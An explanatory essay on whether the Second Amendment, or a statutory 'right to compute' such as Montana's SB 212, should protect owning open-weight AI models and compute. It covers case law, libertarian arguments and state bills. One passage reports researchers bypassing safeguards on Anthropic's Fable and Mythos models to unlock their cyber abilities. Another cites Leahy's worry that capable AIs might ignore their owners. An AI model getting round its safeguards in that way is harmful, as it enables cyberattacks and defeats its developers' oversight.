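# The Second Amendment and "right to compute" analogy for open-weight AI

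## What the Second Amendment protects and what the analogy claims

The "right to compute" argument compares owning a powerful AI model with owning a gun. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". One long-standing defense of it is that a government is less likely to oppress people who are armed. Some libertarians and supporters of rapid AI development apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that if only governments and a few companies have capable models, everyone else depends on those institutions to behave well. They conclude that ordinary people should have a right to own such models and the machines that run them.

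The question has become practical because a ban is now conceivable. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness*, published in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, that governments once considered banning some kinds of code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to banning open source software as such. With AI, some proposals would in practice have ruled out open release of certain frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Their example is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties that continued after release, and a developer cannot patch or supervise copies that other people already have.

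### Weights and compute

Weights are the numbers an AI model uses to calculate an output from a user's input. Training produces them by processing a large body of data on specialized chips. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Compute means the chips, data centers and processing time needed for training and inference.

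Nobel and colleagues object to calling a whole AI system "open" or "closed". They divide it into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing text instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labor. A developer can publish one of these and keep the rest private. Someone who downloads only the weights has a finished product but not the data or machinery used to make it.

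Compute complicates the comparison with guns. Small open-weight models run on a laptop, but the largest need clusters of expensive chips. Nobel and colleagues describe a supply chain that depends on very few companies: Nvidia and Google design the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography equipment. Electricity also limits access to compute, because AI data centers can draw gigawatts and a new grid connection takes five to seven years in some regions. Most developers therefore rent compute from cloud companies, which set the price, priority and contract terms. Nobel and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model remains "effectively constrained by the closed compute layer beneath it" if only a few proprietary clusters can train or serve it.

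A rifle owner needs little besides ammunition, but someone who holds the weights of a very large model may need a cloud company's continuing consent to run it. The holder still has some options, because fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a modest amount of new data, takes far less hardware than training from scratch. Open models also lag in quality by only about three months on average, according to an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nobel and colleagues cite. But the analogy requires a right to hardware as well as to files, and "right to compute" is a name for that wider claim.

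### Self-defense and resistance to tyranny

The Second Amendment is a single sentence in two parts. It states a purpose, "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", and then a rule, "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms, shall not be infringed". For more than two centuries the Supreme Court rarely examined what this meant. Its first thorough treatment came in 2008, in *District of Columbia v. Heller*. Dick Heller, a special police officer who carried a handgun on duty in Washington, wanted to keep one at home, which the District's law made virtually impossible. The Court struck the law down, holding that the amendment protects an individual's right to possess a firearm, regardless of militia service, and to use it for traditionally lawful purposes such as self-defense in the home.

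The majority opinion in *Heller* contains two rationales, an armed citizenry and personal self-defense, and the AI analogy relies mainly on the first, which now matters less legally. At the founding, the militia meant all men physically capable of acting together for the common defense. The armed-citizenry argument originally came from the Antifederalists, who opposed the new Constitution and worried that federal officials would take away citizens' weapons, leave this militia powerless, and then rule through a standing army. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, said the fear of disarmament explained why the founders put the right in writing, while self-defense was the core of the right itself. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court again described self-defense as the amendment's "central" concern in *Wolford v. Lopez*.

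Scalia also addressed an objection that bears directly on AI. If governments may ban M-16 rifles, which are among the weapons most useful in military service, the right seems disconnected from the militia clause. He conceded much of this. He wrote that a militia as effective as those of the 18th century might need arms that are highly unusual in society at large, and that small arms might be useless against modern bombers and tanks. But he replied that such developments could not change the meaning of the right. In law, then, a person may keep a handgun whether or not handguns could deter an army. The political analogy can't use this reply, because it rests entirely on deterrence. It also has a second problem, which is that *Heller* lets governments ban the weapons that would best offset a modern army, and a model strong enough to offset a state looks more like those weapons than like a handgun.

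### How the Court tests a gun law

The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Heller* that the right does not extend to every weapon, carried in any manner and for any purpose. Drawing on a 1939 case, *United States v. Miller*, it said the amendment covers weapons "in common use at the time", and it found support for this limit in a historical tradition of prohibiting the carrying of "dangerous and unusual weapons". Handguns easily met this test because Americans overwhelmingly choose them for self-defense. The Court also did not question long-standing bans on possession by felons and the mentally ill, rules against guns in schools and government buildings, or conditions on commercial sale.

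*Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016) established that novelty alone does not put a weapon outside the Second Amendment. Jaime Caetano had used a stun gun to fend off a violent ex-boyfriend, and Massachusetts prosecuted her for having it. The state's highest court reasoned that the amendment did not cover stun guns because they were not in common use in 1791 and were a modern invention. In a short unsigned opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated *Heller*'s rule that the amendment presumptively extends to all "bearable arms", including those that did not exist at the founding. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Caetano's Erasure* (2020) recounts that the justices faulted three parts of the state court's reasoning and sent the case back. They did not rule that Massachusetts must allow stun guns.

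The present test comes from *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), in which the Court struck down New York's tight limits on carrying handguns in public. It has two steps:

- A court asks whether the law falls within the amendment's plain text. Does it apply to "the people", does it concern "Arms", and does it restrict keeping or bearing them? If so, the law is presumptively unconstitutional.
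- The government may then rescue the law by showing that it fits the historical understanding of the right, usually by pointing to old laws that resemble it. The court considers how many jurisdictions had such laws, how widely people accepted them, and whether they restricted arms in a similar way and for a similar reason.

The old law need not be a "historical twin", particularly where the modern problem could not have arisen at the founding. But a court may not weigh the right against public safety and decide which matters more, a kind of balancing *Heller* had already rejected. Right-to-compute statutes such as Montana's 2025 Act instead use strict scrutiny, under which a restriction survives if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A literal Second Amendment right to a model would therefore come with a different test from the one its supporters have been writing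 into state law.

Lower courts struggled with *Bruen*, and two years later the Supreme Court loosened it somewhat in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). The case concerned a federal law that disarms people under domestic-violence restraining orders. No founding-era law did quite that, but the Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. It held that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the precedents did not describe "a law trapped in amber" (quoted by SCOTUSblog). After *Rahimi*, a modern law must be consistent with the principles behind the old ones but doesn't have to match them closely.

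The Court applied this framework in two June 2026 rulings. In *United States v. Hemani*, the government defended the federal ban on gun possession by unlawful drug users by citing old laws against habitual drunkards. According to *Case Summary* (Dixon, 2026), the Court found those laws too different in purpose and operation to justify disarming regular marijuana users as a category. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) noted that the Court left open whether the government could prosecute with proof that a particular defendant's drug use made him dangerous. A week later, in *Wolford*, the Court struck down a Hawaii rule that barred licensed carriers from bringing guns into shops and other private property open to the public unless the owner expressly agreed. The majority restated *Bruen*'s two steps and added that the inquiry "is not mechanical".

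A larger change may come by next summer, when the Supreme Court is due to rule on bans on AR-15-style rifles in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois. At the argument on December 2, 2026, the challengers and the federal government said that no state may ban these rifles because they are in common use for lawful purposes, according to Gooding (2026) in *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s*. Justice Elena Kagan found it "inconceivable" that no state could ban a technology for being extremely dangerous. Justice Amy Coney Barrett worried that a test based on popularity would leave legislatures few ways to respond to mass shootings, but that one based on dangerousness could also allow bans on the handguns that *Heller* protects. Cruise (2026), in *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case*, reported that Roberts also criticized the common-use test. The choice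 of test would matter to any claim that the Second Amendment literally protects AI models, since popularity would help a model with millions of downloads and dangerousness would count against one that could assist in serious attacks.

### Could a model be an "arm"?

No court appears to have ruled on whether a general-purpose AI model is an "arm", and no litigant is known to have raised the question. Existing legal writing mostly concerns AI built into weapons. Weaver (2022), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, considered firearms containing AI, and The Next Web listed sentry guns, defense drones and autonomous attack vehicles. The question in those cases is what software changes about an existing weapon, while for a language model it is whether the model is a weapon at all.

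The argument that model weights are "arms" starts from the Court's broad definition of the word. It covers implements used for offense or defense, and *Caetano* rules out the objection that the founders had no computers. Models have offensive uses. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, which criminals built on the open GPT-J model to write malware and phishing emails. The same coding ability can help people find and fix security holes in their own systems, which is a kind of self-defense. Until 1996, federal export rules also treated some software as weaponry by listing strong encryption as a munition. And a person can keep and carry a file of weights on a laptop.

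The Court's current wording weighs against this. In *Wolford*, the Court defined an arm as "any weapon customarily used for offensive or defensive purposes". People customarily use general-purpose models to write, program and look things up. A hammer can kill, but no one thinks the Second Amendment therefore covers every hammer. The encryption example also offers little support, because export officials were deciding what might aid a foreign power, not interpreting the Constitution. A model that fills a rack of servers is also hard to call "bearable".

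The case against the analogy looks stronger, and narrowing the claim would not easily avoid it. If an advocate chose a model tuned for cyberattack, which resembles a weapon much more closely than an everyday model does, the government could call it dangerous and unusual. It could also cite the federal appeals court that let Connecticut's rifle ban stand, on the grounds that American lawmakers have long restricted new types of weapon that lend themselves to violent crime. An everyday model avoids these arguments only because it is less like a weapon. Even if a model were protected, *Rahimi* would leave room to keep it from people whom a court had found dangerous.

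### Three separate claims

The literal claim is that the Second Amendment already protects possession of AI models. For the claim to succeed, a court would have to accept that a model is an arm. The protection would then bind Congress and every state, because the Supreme Court applied the amendment to the states in 2010.

A legislature can create a statutory right to compute by ordinary vote, without any such finding, and can repeal it the same way. Conflicting federal law overrides a state's version. The statutes are based on property and free expression and do not mention arms. Whether the First Amendment protects weights is a separate dispute. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning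 Model Weights* (2024) disputed this line of argument on the grounds that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function primarily as instructions for machines.

The political analogy is an argument about power, and its supporters can make it without claiming that any court would agree. The gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense titled an issue "AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment", which could be meant literally or in this looser sense. The analogy also covers more than the amendment does. Corporate control of AI is a large part of what its supporters want to prevent, but the Bill of Rights restrains governments. A company that keeps its weights secret, or a cloud provider that turns a customer away, does not violate the Second Amendment.

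## The argument that open models and compute check state and corporate power

The political analogy has no standard text. Its best-known supporters include a physicist, a hacker, a gun-rights newsletter and the head of one of the largest AI companies, and they have made their cases in podcasts, essays and a debate. Most of what they say fits into four steps:

1. Capable AI is a source of power. Whoever has it can predict, persuade, outcompete or attack people who don't.
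2. A monopoly on that power invites abuse, however decent the first holders are.
3. If many people own capable AI, they can resist, and this deters abuse.
4. People should therefore have a right to own capable models and the compute to run them, and governments should restrict it only for very strong reasons.

The third step is the most open to dispute. The fourth also assumes that wide ownership prevents more harm than it causes through misuse.

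### Why a monopoly invites abuse

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google, co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible and opposes control of it by a few institutions. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Fridman asked him about proposed safety rules for AI companies. Verdon replied that he worried about how close the largest companies were getting to the government. He feared a "government backed AI cartel" with absolute power over everyone else.

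Verdon said that some of the people running big technology companies are good, but that a centralized structure becomes a target for anyone who wants to take it over. He called for a "separation of AI and state" and for everyone to have access to models, to avoid a "neural tyranny" in which very few people control the world's AI and use it to oppress the rest.

Verdon does not object to great private wealth in itself. According to Fortune (2023), he said in the same interview that he was "for billionaires" and likened their influence to proof-of-stake voting, which some cryptocurrencies use to give larger holders more say. He worries about one company dominating the market and sees open models as the remedy, but he mainly opposes a merger of corporate and state power.

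George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, expressed the same fear more personally in a 2023 debate with the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy. Hotz said he could live among superintelligent machines, but he feared a small group having one when he did not. He compared this to a chicken farm, where one man rules many chickens because he is more intelligent. Hotz said that if only trusted people may have open models and compute, then he is one of the chickens. Leahy largely agreed about this danger but disagreed with Hotz about how to address it.

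### The suspension of Claude Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut the public off from a leading model almost at once. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

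The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. But Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos, and that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

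The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch". OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the possibility of another shutoff as a risk to Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

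The newsletter Open Source Defense argued in a July response that people usually defend technological freedom under the First Amendment because it is the only mainstream legal basis for telling the government to leave them alone. It considers the Second Amendment "the better fit" as technology becomes more dangerous, because that amendment's approach is to accept the danger and spread the technology anyway, trusting the good uses to deal with the bad ones. It compared AI to the internet, which grew with little regulation and which it considers both dangerous and hugely beneficial. It also criticized Anthropic and OpenAI for cooperating with the government when they could have sued it.

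The episode supports part of the argument by showing that a government can switch off a model that a company hosts, and that an order aimed at foreigners can cut off citizens too. It is weaker evidence of tyranny, since officials gave a security reason and reversed the order within three weeks. A right to own AI models also would not have helped Fable's users, because it would not have obliged Anthropic to publish the weights.

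The Fable order supports Verdon's point about not relying on who is in charge. In The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025), he said that the Biden administration's stance on AI had pushed him toward the Trump administration. Eleven months later, the Trump administration issued the order.

### How ownership is meant to protect people

In December 2024 the libertarian magazine Reason asked in the headline of its interview with Guillaume Verdon whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". Verdon explained the comparison in July 2025, in an interview with The Atlas Society, a group that promotes Ayn Rand's philosophy. If individuals can buy and control enough AI, he said, there is "a deterrence similar to the Second Amendment". Privately owned guns mean that the state has no absolute monopoly on violence. But Verdon thinks that control now works less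 through violence than through prediction, because an institution that can predict people's behavior can steer it. He wants the people who receive propaganda to have tools as good as those of the people who make it. For example, someone who owns a trusted AI can ask it whether a video is fake.

An armed citizen deters officials by threatening to hurt them, whereas the personal AI that Verdon describes protects people by making manipulation less likely to work, which is closer to what a free press does. It is less useful against abuses that don't depend on deception. People leave a great deal of data with banks, phone carriers and email providers, and the US government can buy or demand much of it. Until recently no agency had the staff to read it all, but AI removes that limit. A private model keeps its owner's conversations with the AI out of those records, but it doesn't protect the rest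 of their data.

Hotz relies partly on an AI in his room that would screen out scams and psychological operations. He also relies on many people having powerful AIs with different goals, so that no single one can dominate. Leahy objected that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI serve its owner. Without a solution, he said, the likely result is many superintelligent systems that deal with one another and ignore people. Hotz doubted that a technical solution exists, and said he would treat his AI as an equal and hope for the best. This is a serious gap in the argument, because people can't use their AIs to check the powerful if they can't control those AIs.

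Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applied the idea of rivalry to a whole society in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He makes similar arguments about cybersecurity and business. He also rejects the hope of a single benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favor some over others.

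In the section on government tyranny, Zuckerberg starts from the liberal principle that people hold all rights and agree to limit some for the common good. He concludes that individuals should have personal superintelligence, with restrictions only "when truly required", which is close to the idea behind right-to-compute laws. He adds that people need a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what they tell their agents.

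The lawyer example works partly because a court hears both sides under the same rules, so two equally good lawyers roughly cancel out. Without such rules, the side that can run a thousand lawyers may win. Zuckerberg also doesn't propose equality with the state. He would give the government early versions of new models, technical staff to help use them and potentially a period of advantage. He expects society's defenders to have more compute than criminals and sometimes better models. He needs a state that is stronger than any criminal but too weak to oppress its citizens, and he doesn't explain how the same advantage would produce both results. Elections and courts might produce both, but people don't get them by owning AI.

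Meta, too, mainly offers access rather than ownership. Billions of people would get free agents, and those who wanted more compute would bid for it in an auction. Zuckerberg says the company will resume releasing some open source models soon. But an agent that runs on Meta's machines could be shut off by the same kind of order that shut off Fable.

Katherine Boyle of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the language of the analogy to argue that technology companies should serve the national interest and deter foreign enemies. *The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025) calls technology the "enforcement layer" for Americans' other rights, much as the Second Amendment protects the First. Boyle also says Americans believe they may use technology for personal leverage and, if necessary, force. But her history of Silicon Valley is about Lockheed's Polaris missile and a Defense Department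 that bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965. Her account treats the government as the customer, so it gives little support to someone who wants a check on the government.

### Have armed citizens restrained governments?

The third step gets much of its appeal from the argument about guns, and scholars disagree about whether it holds even for guns. The law professor Sanford Levinson argued in *The Embarrassing Second Amendment* (1989) that a state can suppress protest more easily when its people are disarmed than when it must expect deaths among its own soldiers and officials. On this view, armed citizens can make repression harder even if they couldn't defeat the state.

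The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found evidence against the idea that citizens need weapons to resist a government. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), they compared 323 violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. They argued that peaceful campaigns succeed more often because they attract more participants and are better at persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying.

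This does not refute Levinson, because Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns that had already begun. If private weapons stop a government from becoming oppressive, there may be no campaign to count, which also makes his claim hard to confirm. But if rulers often fall because their own people stop obeying, as Chenoweth and Stephan argue, then AI that replaces soldiers, censors and clerks would remove a restraint that never depended on private weapons. A monopoly on AI would then be even more dangerous than Verdon and Hotz suggest, but privately owned models would not necessarily make up for the lost restraint.

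Armed citizens also looked formidable because of their numbers. In *Federalist No. 46* (1788), James Madison estimated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose it. Every musket needed a person to carry it, which favored the larger population. With AI, one owner can run as many copies of a model as the available chips allow, so whoever has the most compute has the numerical advantage.

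### Who owns the compute

In *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026), Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman centers her reply to Zuckerberg on compute. She writes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and that Meta is trying to catch up. The personal agents and business tools that Zuckerberg promises would depend on the few companies that control compute and would decide how to allocate it. She argues that he treats government as the only real threat to liberty and asks people to trust the companies.

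Hotz shares some of this concern. He said that one organization with 51 percent of the world's compute would be a problem, and compared this to a "51 percent attack", in which someone with most of a cryptocurrency network's computing power can rewrite its records. By Goodman's figure, four companies, all American, would together control well over that share if they acted together, and so would a government that could give orders to all four.

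Zuckerberg himself raises a version of the problem, writing that an AI able to improve itself might get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. A system with a fraction of the world's compute could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies build a great deal of compute and commit most of it to individuals' goals. The balance of power would then depend on those companies keeping their word, which is the dependence that open models and compute were supposed to avoid.

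Goodman prefers regulation. She suggests requiring cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination, as telephone companies must, and to disclose how much compute they control and who gets it. Companies that build data centers might also have to set some capacity aside for nonprofits, schools and local governments. She notes that Ithiel de Sola Pool, whose *Technologies of Freedom* warned against government control of new media, accepted that freedom for users could require rules for the infrastructure they rely on.

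People who distrust the state reasonably worry that a regulator with power over compute could use it to cut off someone's access. But a right that only restrains governments leaves the 70 percent unchanged. It protects people who can afford to buy hardware and does little for those who must rent it.

### What a weaker model can still do

Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require equality. In 2023 Verdon wanted open models to be "not too far behind" the leaders, and Epoch AI's estimate of a three-month average lag would seem to meet that aim. For many protective tasks, the second-best model is probably enough. Someone who wants to understand a contract or dispute a tax bill needs a model that can do the job, and it matters little whether the tax office has a better one.

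This reply is weaker where two models work against each other, for instance when one searches a network for security flaws and the other tries to fix them first. A short lead could decide the outcome, and the side with more compute can also search more of the network at once. Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead extremely valuable, although he is writing about commercial competition.

A stronger reply is that nobody can remotely switch off a model that runs on its owner's machine. An order like the one in June 2026 would not have stopped copies already downloaded. A reader who commented on the Open Source Defense issue compared this to encryption, arguing that its defenders won mainly because nobody could stop the software and only secondarily through legal argument. This protection does not extend to models that need rented machines, because a government can order a cloud company to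 drop a customer. Downloaded models also age, so their owners fall behind unless someone keeps publishing new ones.

Better hardware could ease the first of these limits. Verdon's company, Extropic, is developing chips that use the random motion of electrons, which conventional chips spend energy suppressing. He told The Atlas Society that the chips would be 1,000 to 10,000 times more energy-efficient for certain probabilistic algorithms. He also said that dense, cheap computing is the hardest part of decentralizing AI. In July 2025 he planned to send test chips to between 200 and 1,000 early customers and to launch a larger chip in 2026. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, and chips that are efficient on some algorithms may not run today's large models well.

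Even if the chips work, data centers can buy them too, so everyone's compute might grow a thousandfold while the largest companies' share stayed the same. People could still run a good enough model at home to help with the contract or the tax bill, but the extra compute would not help them much in a direct contest with an institution that had bought far more of the same chips.

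## Montana's Right to Compute Act and the bills that followed

Montana became the first state to enact a right to compute when Governor Greg Gianforte signed Senate Bill 212 on April 16, 2025. The final text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on two clauses of the state constitution, one on acquiring and protecting property and one on free expression. Legislators found that these clauses "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. The text contains nothing about arms, militias or tyranny. The main provision, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), is in a chapter on agency actions that affect private property.

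### The right and its exceptions

The Act requires any government restriction on people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, which, unlike *Bruen*'s historical test, lets a court consider how good the government's reasons are today.

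The definition of computational resources is broad, covering any tool or infrastructure, digital or analog, that helps to process, store, transmit or use information. Its examples include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning. A laptop, a file of model weights and a data center all seem to qualify.

A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Legislators gave four examples: requiring risk policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, stopping fraud and deception, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and dealing with data center nuisances such as excessive noise. Cyberattacks and weapons development are not on the list, but it is open-ended, so a court could add them.

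The Act's main provision may cause trouble because it describes restrictions on computing with an ambiguous phrase, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This could mean that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that strict scrutiny applies only after someone has shown an infringement. Under the second reading, the Act would add much less to existing law.

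The Act places one duty on people who use AI. If a "critical" AI system controls critical infrastructure, those who deployed it must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized standard. They must do this "after deploying the system", but the Act sets no deadline or penalty. A system is critical if it makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define.

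Senator Daniel Zolnikov's original bill was stricter than the final act on both operators and governments. Operators would have needed to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to review their fallback plans every year and test them. Governments could have restricted computing only for a compelling interest in public health or safety, and fees would have counted as government actions. The final text omits fees, so a city could argue that it may charge for heavy computing without passing the act's test.

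Olness and Dietrich's *Senate Bill 212* (2025) lists only one amendment among the bill's major steps, made in a Senate committee on February 25, so these changes probably date from then. The Senate passed the bill 50–0. The House passed it 61–38, with only three Democrats in favor. Supporters describe the law as bipartisan, which is true mainly of the Senate vote.

### A permit to run large models

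Suppose a Montana city requires a permit to run open-weight models above a certain size. A researcher who runs one on a workstation at home refuses to apply and asks a court to strike down the ordinance.

The Act would almost certainly apply, because it covers cities and permits, and both the workstation and the model are computational resources. If the city argued that running a large model without a permit is no longer a lawful purpose, a court would be unlikely to agree, because any government could then escape the Act by passing the restriction it wanted.

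The city would next need to show a compelling interest. It could argue that large models help people carry out cyberattacks, and a court would probably accept preventing serious attacks as such an interest. The city would have much more trouble showing that the permit is necessary and narrowly tailored. Someone outside the city could run the same model and attack computers inside it. Size is also a crude measure of danger, since a small model tuned for hacking may do more damage than a larger general one. And the city could instead rely on laws that punish attackers. The permit requirement would probably be struck down. A limit on server noise would have a good chance of surviving, because the legislature included nuisance in its list of compelling interests.

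Barkley and Chinault, who work at the Abundance Institute and support these laws, give almost the same example. They imagine a family that needs special approval because its home AI system is too powerful. They call this an infringement because the state would be regulating access to computing power when it should regulate harmful conduct.

The researcher's position is much weaker if the state legislature imposes the permit. The Act covers state laws too, but a later legislature could repeal it or write that the permit applies in spite of it, and the next regular session begins in January 2027. The researcher could still argue that the permit violates the Montana constitution and cite the 2025 finding that the constitution already contains a right to compute. Judges might find that persuasive, but the finding does not bind them, because they decide what the constitution means.

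SB 212 offers no protection against federal legislation because it expressly leaves federal law alone. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. If the bill passed and covered the researcher's model, the researcher would have to argue that the ban violated the US Constitution. Montana tried to go further with guns in a 2009 law declaring that firearms made and kept in the state were exempt from federal regulation, but a federal appeals court rejected that exemption in *Montana Shooting Sports Association v. Holder* (2013).

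The Act restrains only state and local government, so it would not help a researcher if a cloud company closed their account or a developer withdrew a hosted model. It also preserves trade secret law, so a company can still keep its weights secret.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The Montana Act protects owning and using computational resources, but does not mention publishing weights. This is a large gap for open-weight AI, because people can run only models someone has released. Barkley and Chinault say a right to compute would defend against restrictions that stop developers from sharing open models. A developer could argue that uploading a file is a use of a computer, but the Act defines government actions as restrictions on use by a resource's "owner or invitees", and a stranger who downloads a file is not obviously either. A state could perhaps ban new releases while leaving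 people free to run models they already have.

A developer facing such a ban would probably cite the First Amendment and two cases about encryption. In the 1990s, federal export rules required a license to post strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that his source code was expression, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. It found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion over what people could publish. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The court soon withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court issued a new decision.

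*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but indicated that a test less demanding than strict scrutiny would apply, because code also makes computers do things. Under that test, a regulation must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burden no more speech than necessary.

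Rozenshtein's objection, that weights mainly instruct machines, is strong here because hardly anyone learns an idea by reading billions of numbers. Supporters can reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work. They can also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech.

No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as speech. Even if they do, a clear rule against releasing models with proven dangerous abilities might survive the test in *Junger*. A system that let officials approve releases as they saw fit would be more vulnerable, because the *Bernstein* panel objected to that kind of discretion.

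### The bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state lawmakers, adopted a right-to-compute model on August 11, 2025, according to Barkley's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025). The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes the model as "essentially identical" to Montana's law. The wording is very close, but ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* drops the duty to have a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure, so a state that copied it would create the right without that safety measure. The model mentions such policies only as something a government has a compelling interest in requiring.

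Three New Hampshire Republicans had already tried a different route in January 2025, when they proposed CACR 6, an amendment to the state constitution. The amendment, *relating to the right to compute* (New Hampshire General Court, 2025), states in its title that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", a phrase from the Second Amendment. A committee voted 17–0 against the measure, and the House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026.

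A national petition from the same month, the *Petition for Congress and all State Legislatures*, borrows even more of the Second Amendment's wording. It proposes an amendment on "the right of the people" to acquire, keep and use computation resources, again ending in "shall not be infringed". Its argument is mostly about freedom of thought, though, and it compares computing power to the printing press. It comes closest to the armed-citizenry argument in warning that people without advanced AI could not defend themselves against those who have it. The petition seems to have attracted only 23 signatures.

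New Hampshire's next attempt was an ordinary bill, HB 1124, which its sponsor, Representative Keith Ammon, compared to the First Amendment. In comments carried by Business NH Magazine, he said the government would need a compelling reason to stop any combination of logic gates, the basic components of a computer, just as it would to restrict how people combine letters. The comparison makes the bill sound more familiar than it is because, unlike a sentence, a combination of logic gates can operate a machine. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) rests on property, free expression and privacy, and like ALEC's model, it has no infrastructure duty. The House passed the bill on March 11, 2026. The Senate sent it to interim study on May 14, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law.

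The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392) is broader than Montana's law in one way, because it also protects developing and deploying computational resources. It keeps a risk policy requirement and repeats an apparent typo from Montana's law, which cites international standard "4200" although the AI management standard is 42001. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. The full House had not passed it by August, and there is no sign of a vote since. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends this month.

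Barkley and Chinault also list a South Carolina bill, H. 4657, as introduced, but nothing from Idaho, Montana's neighbor. Of these measures, only Montana's has become law.

### Can a statute restrain lawmakers?

A statutory right to compute mainly restrains cities, counties and agencies, because lawmakers can override it. Ohio's bill makes this limit explicit by binding state agencies but excluding the General Assembly from the definition of that term. CACR 6, a proposed constitutional amendment, would have bound later legislatures, but it needed large majorities in both chambers and among voters.

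Barkley replies that the law "doesn't create a new right; it affirms an existing one". He and Chinault add that writing the principle down gives courts, agencies and future lawmakers a clear starting point. This argument has some merit, because judges often have to interpret vague laws, and an agency that wants to stretch its powers would have to explain why the Act allows it.

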